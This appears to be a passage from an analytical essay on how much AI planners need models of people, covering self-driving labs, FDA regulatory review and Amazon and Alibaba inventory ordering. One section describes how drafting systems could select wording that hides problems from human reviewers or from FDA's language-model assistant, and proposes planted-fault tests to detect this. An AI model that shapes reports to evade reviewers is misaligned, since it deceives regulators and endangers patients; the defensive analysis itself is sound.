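Suppose two mixtures both yield 60 when a dispenser is working properly and 50 when its nozzle is partly blocked. The day technician clears the nozzle every morning without logging it, and it is blocked again by evening. If the laboratory runs mixture A by day and mixture B by night, the planner will conclude that A is better by 10 and waste its next round on variations of A. Running both mixtures in random order across both shifts would give each an average of 55. The planner can therefore avoid the mistake without modeling the technician,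 although yields would be better if somebody reported the blockage.

Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, argue that current automated laboratories often "presuppose near-perfect automation". They had people operate a robot arm by remote control to resolve three kinds of fault: an interrupted transfer, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. This approach keeps a person available for events that the planner's format can't represent. Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, argue that an autonomous laboratory needs an agent that can determine when to defer to a human. Their agent chose measurements within limits set by people and flagged failed experiments, and chemists confirmed its judgements about the failures. To defer at the right time, a planner mostly needs to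 recognise the limits of its data and authority. It would need more information about the staff only if it had to decide whom to ask or estimate how long they would take.

### AI systems that direct laboratory workers

Some software already gives instructions to laboratory staff. When the A-Lab has a familiar fault, a recovery program gives a person step-by-step instructions before the station restarts. Staff wrote these programs in advance, so the software needs to identify the fault but doesn't need to predict how the person will respond.

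*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) describes a more ambitious system called APEX. It uses a mixed-reality display to show cleanroom workers the current procedure, their next step and warnings about errors, and it resumes monitoring once they correct a mistake. Its developers compared the thickness of films made by novices with and without this guidance. To give useful prompts, APEX has to track what the worker has done, which is more than an ordinary validity check does, but it doesn't necessarily have to represent what the worker believes.

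Scientists interviewed for *Beyond the Desk* (2026) also wanted systems that would allow for their own limited attention. One imagined an AI that would watch whatever he couldn't while he concentrated on something else. Another proposal was an alarm that would detect an open incubator door and alert a scientist in a different room. A simple alarm could alert everyone every time, but an assistant that interrupts people only when they have missed something would need to estimate what they know, which is a basic part of an intentional model. These were ideas for future systems, so they don't show how much such a model would improve the work.

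People may also change their behaviour in response to guidance. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, operators aimed a robot arm with and without a suggested path on the screen. They headed more directly for the target and took more risks without one, and their behaviour also varied with the kind of path shown. This suggests that a system choosing which path to display would benefit from a model of how the operator responds to each. But everyone did the unguided trials first, so practice may explain part of the change.

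These systems direct individual tasks. An AI that also assigned technicians to shifts or decided who should handle a difficult sample would need estimates of their skill and availability. A table of past error rates might be enough at first, but it could become misleading if technicians changed how they worked because the AI was using the table to assign their work.

### Testing whether information about staff helps

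GPT-5's results improved sharply in the fourth round, when it first received records of handling errors, batch numbers and actual reaction times. But in the same round it gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best mixture, and the staff had just improved the DNA and the cell extract. Smith and colleagues attribute the improvement to these changes together. Any one of them could have caused most of it, and the records may have had no effect.

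There doesn't appear to be a published experiment that isolates the effect of telling a laboratory planner about staff skill, workload or error. A suitable one would run several independent campaigns with the same planner, tools, papers and materials, randomly assigned to three groups:

- The planner receives only the measured results.
- It also receives records of errors, delays and batches, along with anonymous information about the skill and workload of each shift.
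- It receives the same kind of records, but shuffled so that they no longer match the experiments.

The shuffled records would show whether any improvement came from the information or from giving the planner more to analyse. Staff should not know which group they are working for, since they might take more care with one. Because each round affects the next, the researchers would compare whole campaigns by the lowest cost per gram reached after a fixed number of rounds. The difference between the first two groups would show how much abstraction raised that cost. Ginkgo's 480 plates would have been enough for 15 campaigns of 32 plates each, or five per group, though so few campaigns could reveal only a fairly large effect.

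The experiment should also let the planner choose how many samples to run each day, because a simple model of staff is most likely to fail there. Suppose technicians mishandle 10 per cent of samples when there are 30 a day, but rush and mishandle 40 per cent when there are 40. The laboratory then gets 27 usable results from 30 samples but only 24 from 40. A planner that has data only from days with 30 samples, and assumes a constant error rate, would choose 40 and predict 36 usable results. Randomising the order of the samples wouldn't correct this, because the planner's own decision causes the extra errors. The planner would need a model of how the error rate changes with workload, or a manager who limits it to 30 samples a day.

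## Drug manufacturing: regulators as limits and as decision-makers

Synthesis software can treat a regulator as a list of banned substances. A drug factory's regulator approves the manufacturing process as well as the drug. A planner can treat that regulator as a set of limits while the factory keeps to approved settings, but if the factory wants different settings, people at the regulator have to weigh evidence and decide whether to allow them.

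### Inside the design space

ICH's *Pharmaceutical Development Q8(R2)* (2009), a guideline shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, defines a *design space* as the combinations of material properties and process settings that a company has shown to give acceptable quality. The company proposes the space, and the regulator assesses and approves it. After approval, working within the space doesn't count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally starts a regulatory review.

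Here is an invented example. A company dries granules before pressing them into tablets. The dryer runs at *T* degrees Celsius for *t* hours, and experiments between 50 and 70 degrees show that

- the granules are dry enough if *T* + 10*t* ≥ 100, and
- the drug stays intact if *T* + 5*t* ≤ 90.

The regulator approves these two formulas and the temperature range as the design space. Each hour in the dryer costs 100 per batch, and each degree above 50 adds 2. The cheapest permitted setting is 70 degrees for three hours, which costs 340. An optimiser can find it from the limits and the costs alone. Leaving out information about the people who approved the limits doesn't make the answer any worse.

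The limits do have to cover combinations of settings. ICH warns that a set of separately proven ranges is not a design space. Suppose the company had varied the temperature only in five-hour runs and the time only at 60 degrees. It would have found working ranges of 50 to 65 degrees and four to six hours. An optimiser given those ranges would choose 50 degrees for four hours, at a cost of 400, and the granules would come out damp. A better model of the regulator wouldn't prevent this mistake, because the error is in predicting how the granules dry.

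People did the difficult work before the optimiser started. The company's scientists chose the experiments, and assessors judged whether the results were convincing. If the experiments were small-scale, the company also had to justify applying the results to a full-sized dryer. The optimiser received the outcome as a few inequalities.

### Changes that need a filing

The optimiser might notice that 80 degrees for two hours satisfies both formulas and costs only 260. But nobody has tested the formulas above 70 degrees, and the setting is outside the approved space, so the company has to notify the regulator. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, the online text of the federal rule, sorts changes by their potential to harm the product:

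| Potential for harm | What the company files | When it may sell the product | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial (major change) | A supplement to its application | After FDA approves; the rule sets no fixed wait | A change in synthesis that may alter the drug's impurities |
| Moderate | A supplement | 30 days after FDA receives it | Some packaging changes that don't affect quality |
| Moderate, in categories FDA designates | A supplement | As soon as FDA receives it | An added test that gives more assurance of quality |
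| Minimal (minor change) | An entry in the next annual report | Without waiting | Replacement equipment of the same design |

In every category, the company must assess the effects of a manufacturing change before it sells the product.

Researchers at the University of Michigan used synthesis software to find drug routes that avoided scarce ingredients. If the 100-kilogram batch is an ingredient of an approved medicine, switching to a route like theirs could change its impurities and therefore require prior approval under these rules. The factory then couldn't sell anything made by the new route for months, even if the software found the route in minutes.

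A planner could store the table's waiting times as constants. A change's category is harder to store, because someone has to judge whether a hotter dryer has "moderate" or "substantial" potential for harm. The company judges first, but within 30 days of receiving a moderate-change supplement, FDA can reply that the change needs prior approval or that information is missing. Either reply stops the company from selling the product. If FDA later disapproves the supplement, it can order the company to stop distribution.

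The company's own behaviour also affects the category. It can ask FDA to approve a protocol that specifies the tests a future change must pass, which may move the change into a less burdensome category. A later ICH guideline, Q12, gives a similar example in which better risk management moves a change from prior approval to notification. But if FDA is investigating serious doubts about the data behind a drug's original approval, the rule lists changes to that drug as major. A planner that chooses which studies to run this year therefore needs at least a simple function that predicts how its choices will affect next year's waiting times.

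### Review as a random delay

A simpler approach treats the review as a delay of uncertain length with some chance of refusal. Suppose the company in the example makes 50 batches a month and expects to sell the drug for another 36 months. The hotter setting saves 80 per batch, or 4,000 a month. If the chance of approval is *p*, the average wait is *d* months and the filing costs *c*, the expected gain is

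*p* × 4,000 × (36 − *d*) − *c*.

With a 70 per cent chance of approval, a six-month wait and a cost of 60,000, the company expects to gain 24,000 and should file. This assumes that the company gives up if FDA refuses and that the wait doesn't depend on the outcome. The calculation treats FDA as an exogenous process described by two numbers, the chance of approval and the length of the wait.

This model leaves out the company's influence on the decision. If another study would cost 10,000 and raise the chance of approval to 90 per cent, the expected gain would be 38,000. A planner that assumes a constant refusal rate counts only the added expense and skips the study, so the abstraction costs 14,000 in expected gain. The planner needs a model of how approval depends on evidence, but not of why any particular reviewer finds a study persuasive.

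Real figures for *p* and *d* are hard to find. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Can AI predict the regulatory future* cites a 2014 FDA paper in which half of the applications for new drugs failed on the first attempt. Those that succeeded after resubmission did so after a median of 435 days. These applications had to prove that a drug works, so the figures are a poor guide to how a regulator would handle a request to run a dryer hotter.

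Products made at the same plant can also be refused together. In autumn 2025, FDA refused both a pre-filled syringe of Regeneron's eye drug Eylea and Scholar Rock's treatment for spinal muscular atrophy because of faults at one plant in Indiana, according to BioSpace's *Published FDA rejections point to manufacturing, data gaps as key stumbling blocks*. Regeneron found another company to fill its syringes. To plan for this risk, a company needs to know which products share a plant, but it doesn't need to model the inspectors.

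The averages may also shift when the agency's leaders change. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 each of FDA's two main review centres had its sixth director since January 2025. The total number of decisions changed little, from 85 in the first half of 2025 to 79 in the first half of 2026, but Andrew Tsai, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said the turnover had made decisions less consistent. In November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported that the agency had shelved a pilot scheme for faster reviews. A planner could handle the end of the scheme by updating its estimate of the average wait. Less consistent decisions are harder to plan for, because a company's past cases become a weaker guide to its next one.

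### Evidence from rejection letters

When FDA decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a *complete response letter*. The letter describes the deficiencies reviewers found and may recommend how to correct them, as FDA's *Complete Response Letters* explains. In July 2025 the agency began publishing these letters in a central database, starting with just over 200 from 2020 to 2024. Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s CRLs reveal 74% of applications rejected for quality, manufacturing issues* (2025) reports that 150 of 202 letters involved quality or manufacturing issues.

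That share is probably too high for refusals in general. Eglovitch (2025) points out in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* that all the letters in the first batch concerned products that FDA later approved. That batch would contain too many manufacturing problems, because a company can repair a factory and apply again but can't fix a drug that doesn't work. FDA later added letters about unapproved products. When the archive held almost 350 letters, analysts at Jefferies found that more than half cited manufacturing problems, mostly plants that had failed inspections. Poor product quality appeared in 41 per cent and a need for more data in 27 per cent, though a letter can cite more than one problem.

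*Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals* examined decisions by the European Union's medicines committee from 2021 to 2025. Here, by contrast, every refusal involved clinical concerns, and quality problems occurred only alongside them. These results don't show that European reviewers care less about factories, because the study covered formal refusals, whereas many American letters ask for corrections before another attempt.

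The letters are useful for listing likely objections but not for estimating the refusal probability in the formula. The database contains no successful first applications, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a given fault raises the risk of refusal. If half of approved applications had similar faults, a fault might make little difference. The letters also concern applications for approval, so they provide little evidence about changes to an existing process.

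A planner also cannot rely on a steady supply of new letters. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause* (2026) reports that the FDA stopped publishing them in April 2026 after a petition from an unnamed drug company, then released 14 more in July. According to Liu, publication appeared to have paused again by November.

### Tools that draft submissions and predict questions

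Drug companies already use AI to write for regulators. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoIND, a system that drafts parts of the application a company needs before it can try a drug in people. Working from the study reports behind two old applications from the drug company Takeda, the system produced a first draft in 3.7 hours for the one with 61 reports and in 2.6 hours for the one with 58. Experienced writers estimated that the same work would take about 100 hours by hand.

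An experienced regulatory writer gave the drafts 70 and 78 per cent of the available marks. Scores for factual correctness were above 89 per cent in every section, but the drafts were bad at emphasising the most important findings, and the toxicology summaries scored 7 and 37 per cent on this measure. Choosing what to emphasise requires some idea of what a reader needs, so this is where a model of reviewers might help. A rule such as "put safety findings before methods" might also fix much of the problem.

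Eser and colleagues report no critical errors, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. They count omitting a mandatory dose-formulation analysis as a critical error, yet they also report that the drafts always omitted a required analysis of this kind. The researchers work for Takeda and for Weave, which sells AutoIND, and they didn't submit the drafts to FDA. They used GPT-4 Turbo, which newer systems have far surpassed. HLTH (2026) reports that Takeda now also uses Weave's platform to draft replies to regulators' questions. Replying to a question requires less knowledge of the reviewer than predicting it.

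Other tools do try to predict regulators' questions. Peer AI, a start-up in San Francisco, analyses regulators' responses to past applications, taking account of the disease area, the type of submission and the review committee. This is a response function, since it links features of a submission to likely questions. Pharmaceutical Technology gives no accuracy figure for it. The drug company Novo Nordisk has a simpler project that uses AI to find the questions the company receives repeatedly.

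The most explicit model of reviewers comes from the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb and a contractor. *AI-Driven Simulation of FDA DCOA Review to Inform Evidence Planning* (Kaur, Donelson and colleagues, November 2025) describes a set of AI agents that play five FDA roles, including a statistician and a medical officer. The agents comment on how a company plans to measure the benefit that patients experience. Experts judged all 12 of the agents' answers accurate and consistent with guidance. Even if the 12 were a fair sample, a system that is right only 78 per cent of the time would get all of them right about once in 20 tries. More importantly, the experts compared the answers with guidance and not with what FDA reviewers had actually said, so the agents may just be restating the guidance in all five roles.

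There is even less evidence on manufacturing. Modi (2026), in *A Technical Framework for Predicting Regulatory Deficiencies*, proposes software to predict regulators' objections to the manufacturing part of an application, but hasn't trained or tested a model. *FDARxBench* (2026) is a related benchmark of more than 17,000 questions that its developers prepared with help from FDA's generic-drug assessors. It tests whether a model can answer such questions from a drug's label, not whether it can predict which ones an assessor will ask.

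A good test would give a tool past submissions from after its training data ends and compare its predictions with the questions FDA sent. It should also include a simple baseline that always predicts a manufacturing objection, which would be right about most refusals because more than half of the published letters cite manufacturing. The test should measure how many more questions the tool predicts than this baseline when it has a list of past objections, and how many more when it is also told which reviewers will read the file.

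### Guidance as a substitute for a model of reviewers

Some of these systems may not need a model of reviewers, because FDA publishes what it expects. Its guidance document *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA* sorts many kinds of change into the filing categories, and a planner can use it as a table of rules. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) takes this approach for blood glucose monitors. A language model receives one requirement at a time, based on FDA guidance, and decides whether the company's documents satisfy it, fail it or don't address it. The task doesn't require a description of the person who will read the documents.

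Many of regulators' objections also follow from the chemistry. FDA at first refused to approve Gilead's HIV drug Sunlenca because the solution might be incompatible with its glass vials. The solution was highly alkaline, which can damage glass, and Gilead's clinical batches contained glass particles. A chemist could have predicted this objection without knowing the reviewers at FDA.

In other cases the company only had to pay attention to what FDA told it. An analyst told BioSpace that one company had described FDA's reasons for a rejection as unclear, but when the letters became public, the analyst saw that the agency had been clear and consistent throughout. Companies may soon have more chances to ask questions early. Mondaq's *Root Causes* (2026) describes a proposed agreement between FDA and industry that includes new meetings about problems at plants, and guidance by October 2028 on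 how companies can assess their readiness for inspection.

FDA also tries to make its decisions depend less on the individual inspector or reviewer. Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) explains that a new inspection framework took effect in October 2026 and that one of its aims is consistency. If the agency succeeds, two reviewers will give the same answer to the same evidence, so knowing which one has the file won't help a planner.

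Companies evidently think published rules leave something out. Tsai suggested to BioSpace that they could hire former FDA reviewers to help them prepare for inspections. Some of what a former reviewer knows, such as which records inspectors usually request first, could go into a better checklist. The rest may concern how officials use their discretion, for example how much testing persuades them that a change carries only moderate risk. A planner could learn much of that from a few hundred past classifications. For a process with no precedents, it would need either some idea of what worries the reviewers or a meeting where staff could ask them. The meeting seems more reliable, and the staff who attend would model the reviewers instead of the planner.

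### Anticipating questions and gaming the review

A company can use a prediction of what reviewers will ask in very different ways. If a tool predicts a question about impurities, the company can run the missing study and give the reviewer better evidence. The same tool also indicates where reviewers are unlikely to ask anything, and the company could put its weakest results there. Both actions make approval more likely, but the second does so without changing the product or the evidence.

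This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a drafting system writes 100 versions of a report and keeps the one for which the prediction tool predicts the fewest questions. Some versions will score well because they explain a problem clearly, and others because they make it hard to notice. Selecting by score doesn't distinguish between them. Kumar and Garrabrant had the same worry about transit designs whose problems the reviewing engineers are likely to miss.

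But gaming a rule doesn't always require a sophisticated model of people. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a warning letter that FDA sent to a pharmacy in September 2026. Pharmacies may not sell drugs that are essentially copies of approved ones, but they can make a different version if the prescriber determines that the difference matters for that patient. FDA found orders with identical wording, which suggested that somebody had written the statements in advance, and said that the claimed differences looked "pretextual". Someone who uses a stock sentence to satisfy the wording of a rule is treating the regulator as a fixed constraint, so a planner that knows only the rules can still evade their purpose.

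Applicants can also tailor their submissions to the AI that FDA staff use. The agency says that more than 70 per cent of its staff use Elsa, its language-model assistant, according to RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. Clinical Leader (2026) advises companies to write for both human reviewers and software, with structured data that agrees with the narrative. This is good advice if it prevents misunderstandings, but a company could also test thousands of drafts on a similar language model, far more than it could test on a human reviewer, and learn which phrasing leads the model to leave a problem out of its summary.

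As a precaution, a company could use the prediction tool only to decide which studies to run and which plant faults to fix, and keep its scores away from the system that chooses the wording. The company or a regulator could test whether this helps by planting known faults in mock submissions. It would give the predicted questions to only one of two drafting systems, and experienced reviewers would look for the faults without knowing which system wrote each report. If they found fewer faults in the reports written with the predictions, the tool would be helping to hide problems.

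## Amazon's inventory ordering: suppliers as statistics

A drug company may ask its regulator to approve only a few manufacturing changes a year, which leaves it little data for predicting the regulator's decisions. A large retailer orders many thousands of products from its suppliers every week, so it can try two models of its suppliers and measure which one earns more money. Researchers at Amazon have published trials that come close to this comparison.

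### The weekly order

Each week the retailer decides how many units of each product to buy. Buying too few sends customers elsewhere, while buying too many ties up money and warehouse space. Demand varies with the season, suppliers' delivery times are uncertain, and the retailer may have to match a competitor's price cut.

In *Deep Inventory Management*, Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022) describe each product's week *t* by four quantities: customer demand *D*ₜ, the lead time *v*ₜ of an order placed that week, the selling price *p*ₜ and the purchase cost *c*ₜ. They assume the retailer's orders affect none of these quantities. This makes the problem an *exogenous decision process*, in which all the uncertainty comes from outside and everything else follows from the planner's actions by a known rule.

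Here the known rule is stock arithmetic. Let *a*ₖ be the number of units ordered in week *k*, and *I*ₜ₋₁ the stock left at the end of the previous week. The stock available in week *t* is

*S*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁ + Σ *a*ₖ, summed over the past orders for which *k* + *v*ₖ = *t*,

and the stock left at the end of the week is

*I*ₜ = max(*S*ₜ − *D*ₜ, 0).

The "max" is there because the retailer can't sell units it doesn't have. Sales it misses when stock runs out are lost for good. This is realistic, since surveys cited in the paper found that only 15 to 23 per cent of shoppers will wait for an out-of-stock item. The week's reward is the cash the retailer takes in minus the cash it spends, or *p*ₜ × min(*D*ₜ, *S*ₜ) − *c*ₜ*a*ₜ.

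This model represents suppliers only by their prices and lead times, both of which are exogenous processes. In the model, every order arrives in full and in one shipment, whatever its size.

### Replaying the past

These assumptions let the retailer test a new policy on old records. Suppose it began a week with 30 units, received 50 more that it had ordered two weeks earlier, and customers wanted 60. It had 80 units, sold 60 and kept 20. A computer can calculate what would have happened if the retailer had ordered 20 instead of 50 by keeping demand at 60 and the lead time at two weeks. The retailer would have had 50 units, sold them all and lost 10 sales.

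The calculation would be wrong if the supplier had shipped the smaller order sooner, or if it reacted to large orders as the supplier in the earlier invented example did. It also requires data that the records lack. When a product sells out, the retailer sees its sales but not how many more units customers wanted. Madeka and colleagues estimate the missing demand from visits to the product's web page:

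estimated demand = units sold + (purchases per visit × visits while out of stock).

If the site sold 40 units before running out, then had 200 more visits, and 5 per cent of visits normally lead to a purchase, estimated demand is 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 50 units. Lead times are also missing for weeks in which the retailer ordered nothing, so the researchers drew them from a forecast.

Replay makes the learning problem much easier. In reinforcement learning generally, an action changes what the system observes next, so one policy's results may be of very little use for evaluating another. Even with two choices a week, there are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, sequences of choices over 26 weeks. In the worst case, the data a learner needs can grow with that number. In *supervised learning*, by contrast, a program fits a function to a fixed set of examples, and it can score every candidate function on every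 example. If orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or lead times, each product's history is an example of this kind, and a computer can score any ordering policy on all of them.

The paper proves a limit on the error of such scores. Suppose there are *M* products with independent histories of *T* weeks, *N* candidate policies, and a gap of *R* between the highest and lowest possible weekly reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of every policy is within

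*RT* √( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*M*) )

of its true value. With 80,000 products, a million policies and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.0 per cent of *RT*. With a trillion policies it rises only to 1.4 per cent. However, *RT* is the gap between the best and worst conceivable totals, so 1 per cent of it could be a lot of money, and real products aren't independent. A port closure delays thousands of them at once.

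Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much reward a system must lose while it learns. For general problems, the worst-case loss grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions. For exogenous problems whose outside quantities are visible, it grows with the square root of *r*, a number no larger than the number of values those quantities can take. For example, a small shop might hold 0 to 9 units, have two orders of 0 to 9 units each on the way, and be able to order 0 to 9 more. It would have 1,000 states and 10 actions, so the general figure is √10,000 = 100. If demand is the only outside quantity and ranges from 0 to 9, the exogenous figure is at most √10, or about 3.2. Another week of lead time would multiply the number of states by ten but leave *r* unchanged.

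Because the arithmetic for updating stock is known, a program can also calculate how a small change to each number in a neural network would have altered total reward over the recorded weeks, then adjust all the numbers in the direction that raises the reward. Madeka and colleagues call this method DirectBackprop.

### The first trial

The researchers trained their policy on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on the next 19 weeks. They compared it with a "newsvendor" rule, a standard formula that sets a target stock level by balancing the cost of running out against the cost of leftover stock. They also calculated the result for an imaginary buyer who knows all future demand, prices, costs and lead times. On a scale where that buyer scores 100, the trained policy scored 79 and the newsvendor rule 65.

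Better forecasts of those four quantities could have added at most the remaining 21 points in this simulation. That is also the most the retailer could have gained from understanding customers, competitors and suppliers' delivery times, as long as it only predicted them and didn't try to influence them. The 21 points don't include the value of knowing how much suppliers will deliver, because every simulated order arrived in full.

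Amazon then tested the trained policy on real orders for 26 weeks, randomly assigning 10,000 products to either the policy or its existing system, which used a newsvendor rule. The trained policy reduced inventory by about 12 per cent (± 6), with no detectable change in revenue. A model that represented suppliers only by a price and a delay was therefore good enough to improve on Amazon's existing system.

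Madeka and colleagues warn that assuming full delivery could make the simulator rank policies wrongly. A policy that always buys a little extra looks wasteful if every order arrives in full, but the extra stock may be valuable when suppliers deliver less than ordered. They recommend continually checking the simulator against reality. In *Contextual Bandits for Evaluating and Improving Inventory Control Policies*, Foster, Jia and Madeka (2023) later reported "observable gaps between the simulation and reality" when Amazon used the trained policy in trials. They don't say how much of these gaps came from suppliers.

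### Learning how much of an order arrives

Andaz and colleagues set out to correct the assumption about deliveries. The retailer's records showed that a single order often arrived in several shipments over several weeks, and that suppliers often sent only part of what was ordered. The ordering system also rounded some orders up to a full case or to the supplier's minimum.

They start from a simple model in which the supplier has *U*ₜ units available in week *t* and sends a share ρₜ,ⱼ of the delivery *j* weeks later:

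arrivals after *j* weeks = min(*U*ₜ, *a*ₜ) × ρₜ,ⱼ.

If the supplier has 80 units and sends half immediately and a quarter in each of the next two weeks, an order of 100 brings in 40, 20 and 20 units. An order of 60 brings in 30, 15 and 15. The order affects how many units arrive but not how many the supplier has.

The retailer learns *U*ₜ only when the supplier falls short, since a full delivery of 60 units shows only that the supplier had at least 60. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict the arrivals directly. It predicts one shipment at a time, much as a language model predicts one word at a time. Suppose the retailer orders 10 units and receives 0, 3, 5, 0 and 4 over five weeks. (The total is 12 because the system rounded the order up.) The program represents this as three shipments, each with a waiting time and a share of the order: two weeks and 0.3, one week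 and 0.5, two weeks and 0.4. The network learns the probability of each shipment given the ones before it, and the probability that no more will follow.

The model's inputs are the order size, past orders and arrivals, the supplier's minimum and case sizes, how close the order is to public holidays, and the product group, brand and supplier. It learned from orders for 250,000 products placed between May 2017 and February 2019. For some products it predicted nearly full delivery whatever the order size, while for others the predicted share delivered fell as the order grew.

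This is a response function, so it leaves out the suppliers' reasons. The network would learn the same curve whether deliveries fell short because a factory was at capacity, because the supplier was rationing stock among its customers, or because its sales staff suspected the retailer of exaggerating its needs.

The model predicted lead times slightly less accurately than a network trained only for that purpose, with an error 2.4 per cent higher for the median, but it also predicted quantities. A rough forecast of everything that affects stock may be more useful for choosing orders than a precise forecast of one factor.

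### What the better model earned

The researchers trained one policy in a simulator with random lead times and full delivery, and a second in a simulator that used the learned model of arrivals. They tested both in the second simulator over a year of data. The first policy achieved 109.6 per cent of the newsvendor baseline's reward, and the second achieved 117.8 per cent. The second policy ordered more of the products whose suppliers tended to send less than the full amount.

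This comparison favours the newer policy because it was trained and evaluated in the same simulator. The eight-point difference measures how much the older assumption reduces performance if the learned model is correct, but it can't show whether the model is correct.

Real orders are a better test. Andaz and colleagues report three randomised trials, each against Amazon's existing system. For the first, the 2022 trial, they give a slightly larger fall in inventory than the original paper did.

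| Change compared with the existing system | Trained with lead times only | Trained with learned arrivals, first trial | Trained with learned arrivals, second trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Not detectable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Inventory | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | Not detectable |
| Sales | Not detectable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The older policy ordered 31 per cent more units, but sales hardly changed and inventory fell. Units that arrive must either leave the warehouse or stay in stock, so much of the extra quantity never arrived, unless the retailer disposed of stock or many deliveries came after the trial. Missing deliveries may be why the older policy did less well, since a policy trained on full deliveries might order missing goods again and again. In the first trial of the newer policy, the retailer ordered less but sold more and held more stock, so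 suppliers must have delivered a larger share of what it ordered.

If the trials were comparable, assuming full delivery would reduce reward by roughly 3 per cent. But the two trained policies ran in separate trials at different times, and an effect reported as "not detectable" could still be a small gain or loss. The newer policy also held more inventory in both of its trials, which by itself tends to increase sales. The second trial weakens this objection, because the researchers chose a policy they expected to hold about as much stock as the existing system. Inventory rose by only 3.3 per cent, and reward still rose by 2.7 per cent.

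Some evidence also suggests that the newer simulator resembles reality. When the researchers used it to replay the trial of the older policy, the real effect on inventory fell within the simulator's margin of error. They report this check only for inventory.

Engineers included the model of suppliers in the simulator used for training, but the finished policy doesn't use it to place orders. The policy's inputs include the product's brand, stock and past orders, but not the supplier's name. The policy presumably learned to recognise products that tend to arrive short and to order more of them. Information about suppliers was therefore useful for the task, but the planner itself may have learned only this ordering pattern.

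Even in training, the researchers used only part of the response function. To keep the calculations simple, each training step draws a delivery from the model, converts it to a share of the order, and holds that share fixed while it calculates whether a slightly larger order would have been better. If 80 of 100 units arrive, the step assumes that 88 of 110 would have arrived, although a supplier with only 80 units would still have sent 80. A method that accounted for this might earn more, or the difference might be too small to notice.

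### Whether suppliers reacted to the new policy

A model trained on past orders may fail when a new policy starts ordering differently. Andaz and colleagues tested this in their last trial by comparing the model's forecasts for products under the new policy with those for products under the old one. They made 25 comparisons, covering when orders arrived in full, how much had arrived after each of nine weeks, and the error in predicted lead times. Only one showed a statistically significant difference, about as many as chance would produce.

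But the forecasts had become less accurate under both policies. In an earlier test, orders with a predicted 20 to 30 per cent chance of arriving in full within four weeks did so 25 per cent of the time. During the trial, the figure was 40 per cent under the old policy and 38 per cent under the new one. Suppliers, or the conditions they worked in, had changed considerably since the model was trained. The new policy doesn't seem to have caused this, because the change was nearly the same for products it didn't control.

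This check could miss some supplier reactions. In the 2022 trial, the researchers randomly assigned products to the two policies, so one supplier may have sold products in both groups. If the later trial worked the same way, a sales manager annoyed by erratic orders might have delayed all of the supplier's deliveries to Amazon. Deliveries would then have worsened equally in both groups, and the comparison would have shown no difference. A trial of a few thousand products may also be too small for a supplier to notice, whereas a policy that controls every order could change how the supplier plans production.

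To test whether its ordering policy changes how suppliers fill orders, Amazon could assign each supplier, rather than each product, to one of the two policies. After a year, it would compare how much the two groups delivered for orders of the same size. If the groups differed, the policy would have changed how suppliers respond to orders, and past data would be a poor guide to a full rollout.

Foster and colleagues propose an easier way to find errors, which doesn't require a better model of suppliers. In an occasional week, a second program may cut or raise an order by 20 per cent, and it learns which changes increase reward over the following 12 weeks. If it rarely finds a worthwhile change, the policy is probably close to the best that small adjustments can achieve. In a simulator test, the program left 97.7 per cent of the trained policy's orders unchanged. When they deliberately halved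 the stock targets of a newsvendor rule, the program raised 95.8 per cent of the orders. Suppliers in the simulator can't react badly to changed orders. On real orders, the method would also pick up any reaction that appeared within 12 weeks, but not a reputation that took a year to form.

### Alibaba's simpler model

The Chinese retailer Alibaba has had good results without a model of partial deliveries. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that has ordered all the stock Alibaba manages on its shopping site Tmall since October 2025, covering more than a million product-warehouse combinations. In the simulator used to train the system, every order arrives in full after a fixed number of days.

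The system calculates orders with a traditional formula:

order = max(target − stock on hand and on the way, 0).

A neural network chooses the target. In one version, it multiplies learned weights by five numbers based on past and forecast demand. This structure prevents obvious mistakes, such as a large order for a product that already fills the warehouse, and makes the network much easier to train.

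In April 2025, Alibaba extended the system to all its imported products and 87 per cent of its domestic ones. The researchers compared the results with a simulation of the previous systems using actual delivery times. On average, the new system reduced the time a unit spent in stock by one day for imported products and two days for domestic ones, with no noticeable change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that this removed 350 million yuan of inventory and saves 13.3 million yuan a year in financing costs. An earlier pilot showed a reduction of 9.5 days, but Alibaba had chosen those products because they were doing badly, and some would probably have improved anyway.

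Xie and colleagues say that in their general experience, easier training helps more than a more realistic simulator. This is a good argument for fixed constraints, and it comes from a company that has tried the alternative. An earlier Alibaba system accounted for uncertain deliveries during the COVID-19 shortages. However, the paper reports no test comparing the new system with a version that models partial deliveries, so it can't show how much the simpler assumption hurts performance.

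Both companies may have chosen well for their circumstances. Alibaba's lead times are typically five or seven days, and it reviews each product every four or seven days. Amazon's median lead time in the 2022 study was 2.5 weeks. If Alibaba's target is 100 units and 20 of them fail to arrive, the formula adds 20 units to the order at the next review, once the records show the loss. Frequent correction can replace some prediction, but it works less well if the retailer discovers the shortage weeks later or if every other buyer is trying to replace the same missing goods.

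### When the supplier's own goals matter

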